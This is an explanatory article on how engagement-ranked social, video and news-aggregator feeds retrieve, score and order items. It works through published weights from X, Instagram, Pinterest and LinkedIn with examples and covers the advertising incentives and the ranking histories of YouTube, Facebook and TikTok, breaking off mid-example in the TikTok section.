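# Engagement-ranked news and video feeds, and why their selection goals are hard to inspect

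## What is a recommender system, and what does optimising for engagement mean?

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for a user from a pool too large to browse. The items may be songs, products or films. On the services where people get news, they are posts, videos and articles. Researchers built experimental versions in the early 1990s to filter email and online discussion groups. Online shops and media companies later adopted the technique, and Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006. Recommender systems now determine much of what people see on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, and news apps use them too.

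Most of these systems rank items largely by predicted engagement. Engagement is recorded behaviour towards an item: a click, a like, a reply, a share, or time spent watching. Optimising for engagement means setting up the software so that the items a person will probably react to or spend time on come first. Outsiders find this hard to evaluate because users see the items but not the reasons for their order.

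### How many people get news through feeds

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) covers 97,520 respondents in 48 national markets. On average across those markets, 54% of people use social media and video networks for news, against 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own websites and apps. The platforms had never led before, and they lead now mainly because the alternatives shrank: television and news sites have lost 13 and 12 percentage points since 2020, while use of the platforms has stayed roughly level. Dependence on them has grown more clearly. Some 30% of people call social media and video networks their main source of news, up from 22% five years ago, and 12% use nothing else, double the share in 2020. (Each market contributes about 2,000 respondents, so a small country moves the average as much as a large one.)

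Facebook reaches the most people for news, at 43%, followed by YouTube at 34%, Instagram at 26% and TikTok at 20%. American figures look similar, although the question differs. The Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) reports a survey of 5,166 US adults in late August 2026, in which 59% said they get news from social media at least sometimes. Some 40% regularly get news on Facebook, 34% on YouTube and 20% on TikTok, where the share was 3% in 2020. Among adults under 30, 39% regularly get news on TikTok, compared with 4% of those aged 65 or over.

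The use of news aggregators, which gather stories from many publishers, is harder to measure because surveys often group them with other intermediaries. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found in 2025 that six in ten adults get news through online intermediaries, which include social media, search engines and news aggregators. Meta's services reached 39% of adults and Google's 34%.

These surveys measure where people see news, but not how much of it a recommender system chose, since someone who searches YouTube for a broadcaster counts the same as someone who comes across a clip while scrolling. Still, a good deal of the exposure seems to be unplanned. The Reuters Institute found that most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they generally see news there only when they are online for other reasons. X and YouTube are the only networks that more than half of users regard as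 a useful way of getting news. For people who are not looking for news, the platform's selection largely determines whether they see any. Meta announced in 2025 that it would increase the volume of news on Facebook, and the Reuters Institute thinks this probably affected the usage figures.

### Why a platform has to select

Suppose Ana follows 300 accounts that each post five times a day, making 1,500 posts. If she spends half an hour a day on the app and ten seconds on each post, she sees 180 of them, or 12%. A rule has to determine which 180 she sees, and the accounts she follows are a tiny part of what a large platform holds. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Brown (2026) takes up the legal scholar Tim Wu's observation that speech is no longer scarce online, but listeners' attention is.

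The simplest rule is the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Researchers often use it as a baseline. It is easy to understand and check, but it is not neutral, because it gives more space to accounts that post frequently and to those that happened to post shortly before Ana opened the app.

Personalisation means selecting posts using data about the individual user. A chronological feed also differs from person to person, but only because people follow different accounts. Brown lists the data a personalised system uses: demographic attributes (such as age, location and language), the user's network of friends and followed accounts, and the user's past behaviour, which carries the most weight. From these the software estimates how Ana will react to a post, based on how similar people reacted to similar posts.

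### The social feed, the video platform and the news aggregator

A recommender system first retrieves candidates, which are items it might display but has not yet ranked. What it can show depends on where those candidates come from. In a hypothetical example, a fire breaks out at nine in the evening at a chemical plant three kilometres from Ana's home. At seven the next morning, she opens three apps.

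The first is a social feed, such as Facebook's. These services developed around what the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report* (2025) calls the social graph, which in practice meant posts by a user's own friends and contacts. At the top, Ana might find her cousin's photograph of the smoke, with forty comments under it. Next comes a quarrel between two acquaintances over whether the mayor ignored a safety warning. The fire service's notice telling residents to keep their windows shut is far down because it has drawn hardly any replies since it was posted at half past nine the night before. She might also miss the notice in a chronological feed, because several hundred newer posts would appear above it.

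On a video platform such as YouTube or TikTok, personal connections count for less. The Reuters Institute describes these networks as driven by creators and "must see" hits. The platform might first recommend Ana a twelve-minute video about a plant explosion in another country, by a creator she has never heard of, because people who watch films about engineering failures tend to finish it. It might then show her live footage of the smoke and a man in a car claiming the authorities are hiding something. The two kinds of service have become more alike, since Facebook, Instagram and X have all given video a higher priority in their ranking.

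A news aggregator draws mainly on publishers. It might offer Ana the regional newspaper's report, a national broadcaster's summary and an article on the plant's owner. People install NewsBreak or go to Google News because they want news. Google Discover, by contrast, is a personalised mobile feed that appears without anyone asking for it. It mixes news with videos and older articles according to the user's interests and search history, so Ana might find a story about the fire between a recipe and a football transfer. This mix can change without notice. The Reuters Institute cites a report that Discover traffic to Reach, a large British news publisher, fell by 46% in the second half of the year. Reach's chief executive told investors that the platform was prioritising user-generated content and video.

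### Engagement as a stand-in for value

The selection objective of a recommender system is whatever its operators have set it up to increase, whether or not they state it. In most feeds, that is mainly predicted reactions, which the software adds up into one score per item. Brown, citing a description of these systems by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, points out that no real platform optimises for engagement alone; the score typically also falls if an item looks like clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account.

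Companies cannot directly observe whether an item was worth a reader's time, so they use engagement as a substitute. The platform records behaviour on every item for every user at almost no cost, whereas a survey reaches few people and interrupts them. Behaviour is also informative, because people tend to finish videos that interest them and abandon those that bore them.

The same behaviour can have very different causes. Ana finds the fire service's notice, reads it in four seconds, shuts her windows and puts the phone down. Later she spends eleven minutes on the quarrel about the mayor, which provokes her into two replies, and she goes to bed annoyed that she read it. By the engagement record, the quarrel was much the better item, but Ana would say the notice was.

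Economists and computer scientists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from a person's behaviour, from stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences. Brown objects that this behaviour is uninformative about what people want on reflection. He bases the objection on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are spontaneous, and second-order desires, which concern the desires a person would like to have. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. Anyone who had only the record of her daily attendance at the office would conclude that she wants to practise law, and a system that learned from that record would send her more legal work.

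This argument is about what behaviour can show, and it leaves open how often people's behaviour in an actual feed differs from their considered wishes. Stated preferences are an imperfect measure too. People misremember what they do and may give answers that flatter them, and Brown accepts psychologists' finding that people form some preferences only when asked about them. Survey data do show that heavy use and low regard can go together. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 figures, 54% of people use social media and video networks for news, yet only 22% trust the news they find on social media, compared with 37% who trust news overall. The Reuters Institute interprets this as people putting convenience ahead of confidence. That seems plausible, and a company that counted only visits would miss it.

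Nobody can infer the objective from the result. The quarrel could be near the top of Ana's feed because the system gives weight to replies, time spent, or posts by people she knows. All three objectives would produce the same screen that morning, but their results would differ on other days.

### Accuracy, diversity and relevance

Three qualities come up repeatedly in disputes over whether engagement ranking serves readers, and all three words have competing uses.

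An item is accurate if its factual claims are true and its presentation does not mislead. Engineers also call a recommender system accurate when it predicts behaviour well. A system could be highly accurate in this second sense and still fill a feed with falsehoods, if it correctly predicted that people would click on them.

Diversity is the range of sources, topics or viewpoints in a set of items. A feed can be diverse in one of these but not the others. For example, twenty videos about the fire by twenty creators who all blame the mayor have different sources but the same topic and viewpoint. Researchers who report that a feed is more or less diverse therefore need to specify whether they measured sources, topics or viewpoints.

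Relevance is how much an item bears on a particular reader's needs and interests, as that reader would judge them after some thought. The notice about windows is highly relevant to Ana and of no use to someone 200 kilometres away. Companies often use the word to mean predicted interest, which is close to predicted engagement. In that sense, the claim that a feed shows people "relevant" content is nearly true by definition.

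The three can conflict. The most relevant item for Ana at seven in the morning may be a single official notice, which adds no diversity, and a wider range of sources may include the man in the car.

### Amplification and the ways of studying a feed

Critics of engagement ranking often charge that it amplifies some kinds of content. Amplification is extra exposure that an item gets from ranking, and it means little until someone names the baseline. As a ratio,

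amplification = views under the ranking in use ÷ views under the baseline.

Suppose 900 people see the quarrel about the mayor in their ranked feeds. If a chronological feed would have shown it to 300 people, the ratio is 3, and the ranking tripled its audience. If the baseline is instead a feed that shows every post to all of the authors' 1,000 followers, the ratio is 0.9, and the same ranking slightly reduced the audience. Neither baseline is the correct one, but the chronological feed has the advantage that researchers can observe it on the platforms that offer it, while the feed in which everyone sees everything is hypothetical. Sharing also complicates the count, because some of the 900 saw the post only after a friend shared it, and that friend might not have seen it without ranking.

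Researchers have four main ways of finding out what a feed does. In a randomised experiment, they randomly assign users to different versions of a feed and compare what those users go on to see, do or think. In a sock-puppet audit, they run automated accounts with scripted habits, such as watching only videos about industrial accidents, and record what the platform recommends to each. In data donation, real users share records of what the platform showed them. In a code audit, researchers read the ranking software itself, where a company has published it or a regulator has obtained it. Without the trained models and the user data, they can rarely tell from the code how a given post would score.

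## How does a feed score and order its items?

When Ana opens her social app, the platform's software runs a pipeline, a fixed sequence of steps that ends in an ordered list. It retrieves candidate posts, predicts how she will react to each one, combines the predictions for each post into a single score, removes posts that break the platform's rules, spaces out repetitive ones and adds advertisements. Twitter, now X, reported in 2023 that its pipeline ran about 5 billion times a day and took under 1.5 seconds on average. Engineers at Instagram, LinkedIn and Pinterest describe much the same design, with additions specific to each company.

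### Retrieving candidates

Predicting reactions in detail takes a lot of computing, so the system first narrows the pool of items with methods that need less. Each time the feed loaded, Twitter picked out about 1,500 posts from hundreds of millions. Pinterest retrieves about 2,000 items, according to *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026).

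Posts from followed accounts are easy to find. The standard method for finding other items is a "two-tower" model, which *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) explains. One neural network converts what the platform knows about the user into a list of numbers, and another converts each item into a list of the same length. Training brings the two lists closer together when users engage with an item. To compare them, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Suppose each list has only two numbers. Ana's is (0.9, 0.2), a post about the plant fire has (0.8, 0.1), and a football clip has (0.1, 0.9). The fire post scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and the clip scores 0.27, so the system retrieves the fire post first. Real lists are much longer, and nobody assigns a meaning to each position.

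Engagement affects which items are retrieved before any ranking takes place, and an item that no source retrieves cannot appear, however well it would have scored. Twitter listed follows, mutes, blocks, likes and reposts among the signals it used for retrieval. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced a post through the company's released code and found that by 2025 X was merging about 35 sources of posts from accounts the user does not follow.

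### Predicting each reaction

For each candidate, a ranking model then estimates how likely the user is to react in several ways. The guide that X (2026) published with its code lists fifteen reactions. Eleven are welcome or neutral, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching a video or pausing on a post. The other four are marking a post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. Some platforms also predict quantities, such as how many seconds a person will spend on an item.

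The model learns these estimates from records of past behaviour. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's training data. Each example is an impression, which is one post shown to one member, and the labels record whether the member then liked it, commented, shared it, or stayed on it for longer than a set time. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. If the model is well calibrated, a reply probability of 0.015 means about 15 in every 1,000 comparable impressions would lead to a reply.

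### The value model

The value model combines the predictions into one score. Its basic form is a weighted sum:

s(c) = Σ_j w_j p_j(c)

Here c is a candidate item, and j is a kind of reaction, such as a like or a reply. p_j(c) is the predicted probability that this user will react to c in way j, and the weight w_j is the number of points the platform gives to that reaction. The score s(c) is the sum of the products w_j p_j(c) over all kinds of reaction, and the feed puts the items with the highest scores at the top.

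Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities from the weights. The probabilities are forecasts that the user's later behaviour can show to be wrong. The weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth, so they can only be right or wrong relative to some further goal.

In 2023 Twitter published a set of weights that included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose that two posts about the city's finances are competing for a place in Ana's feed. One is the local newspaper's report on the budget, and the other is an angry post about the mayor's expenses. The model expects Ana to be twice as likely to like the report, but almost four times as likely to reply to the angry post. Counting only these three reactions, the scores are:

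budget report: 0.5 × 0.06 + 1 × 0.010 + 13.5 × 0.004 = 0.094

angry post: 0.5 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.012 + 13.5 × 0.015 = 0.2295

The angry post gets the highest score by a wide margin. About 88% of its score comes from the reply term, even though the predicted chance that Ana will reply is only 1.5%. Li and Gao note that X cut the reply weight to 5 in the weights it published in August 2026. The table shows the effect of different reply weights when the other two weights stay at their 2023 values.

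| Post | Like probability | Repost probability | Reply probability | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 | Score, reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget report | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.094 | 0.060 | 0.044 |
| Angry post | 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.2295 | 0.102 | 0.042 |

The angry post stays ahead even after a large cut to the reply weight, w. The two scores are equal when 0.040 + 0.004w = 0.027 + 0.015w, so the budget report leads only when w is below about 1.18.

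Reactions that suggest annoyance have negative weights. The 2023 list, which Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduces in full, has −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. With a weight that large, even a very small chance of a report can change the order. If the model predicted a 1 in 2,000 chance that Ana would report the angry post, the post would lose 0.1845 points and drop to 0.045, well below the budget report.

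The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one particular user, so a post with 400 replies can score high for Ana and low for her neighbour. People often misread the weights as points for reactions a post has already collected, with each reply earning it 27 times as much as a like. Past reactions matter because they feed the predictions. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, notes that as reactions to a new post come in, they soon dominate the model's other inputs. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, warned that doubling a post's score might less than double its reach or more than double it, depending on how users respond.

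No term in the sum measures accuracy. If the newspaper had got the budget figures wrong, the mistake would have changed the item's score only by changing how people were expected to react. All fifteen predictions in X's 2026 guide are also about behaviour. Whether false posts do better than true ones depends on how people react to each.

### Filters, variety and advertisements

Some rules override the scores. Before scoring, X removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, posts containing muted words and posts over a certain age. Bekavac and Mayer found that the age limit in the 2025 code was 48 hours. X would therefore remove a three-day-old safety notice before scoring it, even if the notice still applied. After selecting the top posts, X also checks for deleted posts, spam and violent material. The 2025 code also contains four filters that,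 if switched on, remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

Other rules adjust the score. With the default settings in the 2025 code, X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the author, and by another 0.75 if the post is a reply, though the live settings may differ. If the angry post were a reply from someone the user does not follow, it would keep 56.25% of its score under these defaults, falling from 0.2295 to 0.129, still above the budget report's 0.094.

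Scoring each post separately can fill a feed with near-repeats, because posts by the same author tend to appeal to the same person. According to *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, codepointer's reading of the 2026 code, X therefore reduces the score of each further post by an author, down to a minimum fraction of its original score. If the successive factors were 1, 0.6 and 0.4, three posts by one author that each scored 0.20 would count as 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08. Another author's post that scored 0.10 would then rank above the third. This produces variety of authors, but not of topics or viewpoints.

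In the 2025 code, X inserts advertisements at fixed positions in the finished list, along with other items such as suggestions of accounts to follow, so an advertisement does not have to outscore the posts around it. The 2026 release also includes checks meant to keep advertisements away from sensitive posts.

### How Instagram tunes its weights

Nobody can work out the weights from first principles, so companies find them by trial. In *Baseline and Incremental*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta tunes the weights for Instagram Feed by online Bayesian optimisation against a few north-star metrics, which are company-level measures of success such as the number of people who use an app each day. The software gives different groups of users different weights and fits a statistical model of how the metrics respond. It then uses that model to choose the next weights to try, favouring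 those that look promising or whose effects are still uncertain. Because the value model is a formula and not a trained network, engineers can add a term by changing a configuration file. They can ship or reverse such a change in hours.

The paper's main subject is a weakness in taking the predictions at face value. On Instagram Feed, the predicted probability that a person will like a post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with that person's own past rate of liking. Much of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer's habits and says little about the post. (The figure does not mean that habit makes up 69% of the prediction. On another measure in the paper, the variation in viewers' past like rates amounts to 22% of the variation in the predictions.)

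A viewer's general habit of liking posts applies to every post in their feed, but it can still change the order because the score adds likes to other reactions. Suppose a value model gives a like a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 2, and Ben likes 42% of the posts he sees. For Ben, a friend's holiday photo has a like probability of 0.44 and a share probability of 0.01, so it scores 0.46. A local news story has probabilities of 0.38 and 0.03, so it scores 0.44 and ranks below the photo. For someone who shares as often as Ben but likes a tenth as many posts, the like probabilities would be 0.044 and 0.038, and the story would rank first, with 0.098 to the photo's 0.064. The posts' relative appeal is the same for both viewers, and the order differs only because Ben likes more posts overall.

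Chen and colleagues call the level of engagement that would have occurred anyway the baseline. The amount by which a post exceeds it is the incremental part. Most earlier methods try to remove the baseline, but they argue for keeping it, because a habitual liker's likes are real engagement and a widely loved post deserves to travel. Their value model gives each part its own weight:

s(c) = Σ_j [w_j^r p_j(c) + w_j^i Δ_j(c)]

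The superscripts r and i mark the weights on the raw prediction and on the incremental part. In the simplest version, Δ_j(c) is p_j(c) minus the baseline, or zero if p_j(c) is below the baseline. The prediction for Ben's photo is 0.02 above his baseline of 0.42, and the prediction for the news story is below it. If likes counted only for that excess, the story would score higher, 0.06 to 0.04. Because each part has its own weight, Meta can set the scoring anywhere between the two results.

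The baseline can be the viewer's, but it can also be the post's average across all viewers, which adjusts for the post's popularity, or a statistic calculated from the other candidates in the same request. With the last of these, whether a reaction probability stands out depends on how strong the other candidates are.

To find out whether both parts were useful, the team tested six terms already in service. For each term, it compared four groups of users, each with 3% of traffic, over seven days. One group's feed had neither part, one had only the raw prediction, one had only the incremental part, and one had both. The team judged each term by measures drawn from the criteria it would have used at launch, which gave 13 comparisons across the six terms. The version with both parts did better than both single-part versions in 11 of them, but both differences were statistically significant in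 only seven. The experiment shows that neither part was redundant at the weights in use. However, the single-part versions kept weights that Meta had set for live use, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a retuned version might have done better.

One of the six terms predicts whether a viewer will share a post outside Instagram. Including both of its parts, rather than neither, raised such shares by 59% and the number of times people opened the app by 0.088%. Weights can therefore greatly change what people do in the feed with little effect on how often they return.

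### The objective sits in several places

Engineers influence what Instagram's feed selects for when they define the labels, before they set the weights. For some of its predictions, Instagram counts a video view as a success only if the viewer stays longer than three-quarters of viewers do on videos of similar length. A label based on plain seconds favors long videos. Changing the label removes most of that advantage without changing the weights, so someone who inspected only the weights would miss the change.

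The weights are the easiest part to adjust. Zhou and colleagues call them Pinterest's primary means of responding to new business priorities, because the company can change them without retraining the ranking model. They also describe the usual tuning as slow and hard to reproduce. Engineers run repeated experiments for weeks or months, and decision makers then choose among results that improve some metrics and worsen others, without a clear view of the available trade-offs. This process normally produces one set of weights for all users.

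Pinterest has begun to replace that arrangement with a learned program that picks weights for each request. The program sets two of the weights, one for saving an item and one for going on to view related items, by choosing among 49 combinations. Managers set a single number that determines the balance between these two goals. In live tests, the share of visits that Pinterest classes as successful rose by 0.13%. Such a system has no single list of weights to publish, because the weights may differ between two people, or for the same person at different times of day. *AgenticRecTune (2026)* describes a further step, in which language-model agents choose the settings for combining predictions and promoting variety, and the developers test the results on live users.

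Filters are also part of a feed's objective. A 48-hour age limit favors recent material more strongly than any weight could, because no score is high enough to get an older item past it.

The final layer is the measure a company uses to decide whether a change goes live. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), the developers choose weights that raise measures of whether users return while leaving immediate engagement unchanged. The formula looks the same as one tuned for clicks, and only the test used to choose the weights differs. The test can also vary within one company. Chen and colleagues report that Meta judges a term by the measure it was built to move. Meta launched one term because interest in recommended posts rose by 0.63%, although time spent in the feed fell by 0.118%. It approved another because people saw 0.665%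 more posts, as photos and shorter items moved up, while the number of visits stayed flat. A company can therefore say truthfully that it ranks for interest, or for visits, and be describing only one of these layers.

### How past rankings become training data

A ranking model trains on records from feeds that earlier versions of the model arranged. LinkedIn trained its previous ranker on three weeks of impressions and then updated it every day. Its new ranker learns from member histories drawn from a year of data and also gets daily updates. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which the system determines what people see and their reactions become the next round of training data.

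Several biases distort the data on users' reactions. A user who didn't reply to a post may have been indifferent to it or may never have seen it (exposure bias). Posts near the top get more attention regardless of their merit (position bias). Users also choose which of the posts they see to react to, so their reactions are not a representative sample of their opinions (selection bias).

Using rates instead of totals solves only part of the problem. Suppose that 10% of viewers would reply to either of two posts, but the system shows one to 1,000 people and the other to ten. The first would get about 100 replies and the second about one. Their reply rates should be equal, but there is a 35% chance that none of the ten viewers replies. The second post then looks worthless, so the system shows it less and doesn't collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. In practice, the model reduces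 this error by also using data from similar posts, but that data also depends on which posts the system chose to show.

Narayanan argues that the data therefore matter more than the code. Two different algorithms trained on the same records will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of records. Companies can weaken the loop by deliberately varying what they show. Pinterest, for example, trained its weight-picking program on requests with randomly chosen weights, so the records included settings its existing system would not have used. This breaks the loop only for the weights, because the retrieval and prediction models behind those requests had still learned from earlier feeds.

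### Transformers and language models as rankers

The prediction step has changed quickly in the past two years. Older ranking models relied on thousands of features that engineers designed by hand, such as how often a user had liked a given author's posts. Newer models use transformers, which are good at finding patterns in sequences and are also the type of neural network behind large language models. LinkedIn's version processes up to 1,000 posts a member has been shown, in order, each followed by what the member did. It then predicts the member's actions on new posts, much as a language model predicts the next word.

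Hertel and colleagues report that this let LinkedIn drop about 80% of its features. In live tests against the old ranker, time spent rose by 2.10%, and likes, comments and reshares together rose by 3.52%. LinkedIn had to keep measures of each post's popularity, which can't be measured from a member's own history. X says it has gone further and removed every hand-engineered feature. Its ranker adapts Grok's transformer design but learns mainly from the user's record of likes, replies and shares.

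Other companies use language models more directly. Netflix has built a ranker that reads a text description of what a member has watched, and Li and Houthooft (2026) report in *GenRec* that it beat the existing ranker in a large live test with far fewer labelled examples. LinkedIn also tried language-model rankers but found that its purpose-built transformer balanced results and running costs better. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta is working on merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

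So far these changes have mostly improved the predictions of users' reactions and left the way they are combined into a score unchanged. X's 2026 system and LinkedIn's new ranker both still combine predicted reactions using weights. X also prevents its transformer from comparing candidate posts with one another, so a post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the batch.

*LIGE-GR* (2026) describes how Instagram has been testing a system that scores whole lists of videos for Reels, its short-video feed, because a video's value may depend on what comes before it. The baseline system builds a list one video at a time and keeps only the best partial list at each step. The tested version keeps six, so a video that looks second-best at first can still end up in the chosen list. In week-long tests on about 3% of users, keeping six lists mainly raised likes and reshares. A version that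 also accounted for video length improved all four reported measures, but the recommended videos became less fresh. Every version used the same weights in the score for each video.

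## Why do platforms rank for engagement?

Companies choose the weights in their value models, and on most large feeds they choose weights that keep people reacting, watching and coming back. The main reason is financial, because most of these services make their money from advertising and can only show advertisements to people who are using them. Behaviour is also much easier to measure than accuracy or usefulness, which makes it a more practical basis for ranking.

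### The advertising arithmetic

Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $64.60 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of it, or 97.6%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). That income is the product of two numbers:

advertising revenue = advertisements shown × average price per advertisement

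Meta showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier, and the average price rose 14%. Together, these increases account for the 26% growth in advertising revenue, allowing for rounding (1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254).

The number of advertisements shown depends on how many people use the apps, how much each person looks at, and how densely the company places advertisements among the posts (the "ad load"). Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, whom PPC Land quotes, attributed a 14% rise in advertisements shown in the second quarter to growth in engagement and users and to changes in ad load. Meta's results for that quarter put daily users at 3.60 billion in June, up 3%, so advertisements shown per person rose by about 11%. The published totals do not show how much of that increase came from people looking at more and how much came from Meta placing advertisements more densely.

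Meta's quarterly revenue of $60.80 billion from 3.60 billion daily users comes to about $16.90 per person, or 19 cents a day. A single visit earns little, but if Meta could show 1% more advertisements at the same price, it would gain about $608 million a quarter. This is an upper estimate, because extra advertising space tends to push prices down.

Engagement also affects the price of advertisements. Suppose that after the chemical plant fire Ana watches three videos about air purifiers to the end. This is evidence that she might buy one, so a manufacturer will pay more to reach her than to reach someone picked at random. Every reaction gives the platform more evidence of this kind. Prices also depend on how much advertisers in a region have to spend. In the second quarter, Meta showed 9% more advertisements in the US and Canada at prices 20% higher, and 17% more in Asia-Pacific at prices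 1% higher.

Some platforms earn money from engagement through commissions as well as advertising. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a video platform with over 400 million daily users that sells advertising and takes commissions on virtual gifts to live-streamers and on products sold through videos. All three sources of income depend on people using the app, and the platform sets its ranking weights based on its business goals.

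The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* describes ranking by predicted engagement as a good fit for advertising-funded businesses. However, two theoretical models show why a company that maximised revenue would not always maximise viewing. *Slide or Feed* compares showing one video at a time with showing several to choose from. Under some conditions, the first layout leads people to watch more, while the second earns more from advertising. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) treats attention as something a platform can either sell to advertisers or give to creators, who work harder when they expect an audience. The mix that earns the most includes some items that are not the best choice for the viewer who gets them.

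### Behaviour is cheap to record and quick to test

A platform funded by subscriptions or by the state would still find it hard to do without engagement data. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, summarise the technical case for using it, which the field had accepted by the early 2010s. Behavioural signals are more plentiful than ratings, and they avoid the problem that one person's four stars is another's three.

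Volume matters most when a company tests a change. A common rule of thumb puts the number of people needed in each group of an experiment at about

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the metric and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. (This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size at the usual 5% significance level.) If σ is as large as the metric's average, detecting a change of 0.1% takes 16 million people per group. A large platform has them. But if one user in 1,000 answers a survey, the same two groups yield only 16,000 answers each. With the same relative spread, the survey could then reliably detect only changes of about 3.2% or more. Several of Instagram's launch decisions turned on movements of well under 1%. A ranking change that raised visits by 0.1% and lowered satisfaction by 1% would therefore look like a success, even at a company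 that ran the survey in good faith.

Accuracy is harder still. Someone checking whether the mayor ignored a safety warning would have to get the correspondence and talk to the people involved. That might take days, and by then most of the audience for the claim would have moved on. The feed has to rank the post within seconds of Ana opening the app. A company that rules on political claims also makes enemies, and there are far more posts than people to check them.

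How companies divide work reinforces this. Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that its engineers paid little attention to what posts contained: "To us, all the content is just an ID, a different number." They relied on separate safety teams to remove harmful posts. Ding's account appears in a March 2026 investigation of Meta and TikTok that MyJoyOnline republished.

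### YouTube: from clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube's early recommendations relied heavily on clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 the company switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of recommendations, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. The investor John Doerr recounts in *Measure What Matters* (2018) that YouTube's leaders had meanwhile set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, which they reached.

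Gamba and colleagues find two explanations for YouTube's switch to watch time. The first is that a person who finishes a video probably got what the title promised, so watch time was a better guide to quality. The second is that longer sessions leave more room for advertisements, and YouTube was trying to make its advertising business work at scale. Both can be true, since a company has good reason to adopt a measure that serves both its viewers and its revenue. The episode doesn't show which YouTube would have put first if the two had conflicted.

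Watch time has its own weakness, because people also sit through videos they later regret. YouTube responded by asking some viewers to rate a video they had watched from one to five stars. According to Goodrow, it counts only watch time rated four or five as "valued". Few people answer, so YouTube trains a model on the responses it gets to predict how everyone else would have rated what they watched. This gives YouTube an estimate of satisfaction for every video and viewer, but it also brings back some of the original problem, because the model has to infer most people's satisfaction from their behaviour, and YouTube can check those inferences only against people who answer surveys.

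### Facebook: points for comments, and for anger

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as good for people's well-being and predicted that they would spend less time on the site. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported another motive, using documents that former employee Frances Haugen had copied. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

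The documents included a points system for measuring success. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to how closely the people were connected. Before multipliers, 200 likes on the fire service's notice would have earned 200 points, while 40 significant comments in the quarrel about the mayor would have earned 1,200. These points applied to reactions that had already happened, unlike the weights that Twitter later published. Facebook's ranking then favoured posts that it predicted would produce these reactions.

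Facebook's own researchers soon found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and wrote that the approach was having unhealthy side effects on politics and news. Facebook also had complaints on file from European political parties, which said the change had pushed them towards more negative messages. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. These are the parties' own accounts, and they may have had other reasons to attack their opponents.

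The history of the "angry" emoji's weight is better documented. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017 and cut "angry" to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, and in September 2020 the company set the weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall, so Facebook could apparently have made the change earlier without reducing engagement.

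In 2020 Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts that the system expected to travel through long chains of reshares, as the company had already done for civic and health content. According to an internal note that the Journal published, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change widely if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. A Facebook spokesperson told the newspaper that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. This is a fair point about the causes of polarisation, but it does not address Zuckerberg's reported reluctance to extend the change.

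### TikTok: a formula without its values

The New York Times obtained an internal TikTok document in 2021 called "TikTok Algo 101". TikTok confirmed that it was genuine and explained that its engineers had written it for colleagues without a technical background. It gives adding daily active users as the company's ultimate goal, and retention (whether people come back) and time spent as the two measures that the video feed should raise in pursuit of it. It also includes a simplified scoring formula:

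s = P_like V_like + P_comment V_comment + E_playtime V_playtime + P_play V_play

This is another weighted sum of predictions, in which the Vs are the weights and E_playtime is the expected viewing time. The newspaper did not report the V values, and the formula reveals little without them. Suppose V is 5 for a like, 10 for a comment and 1 for a play, and TikTok is choosing between two videos.

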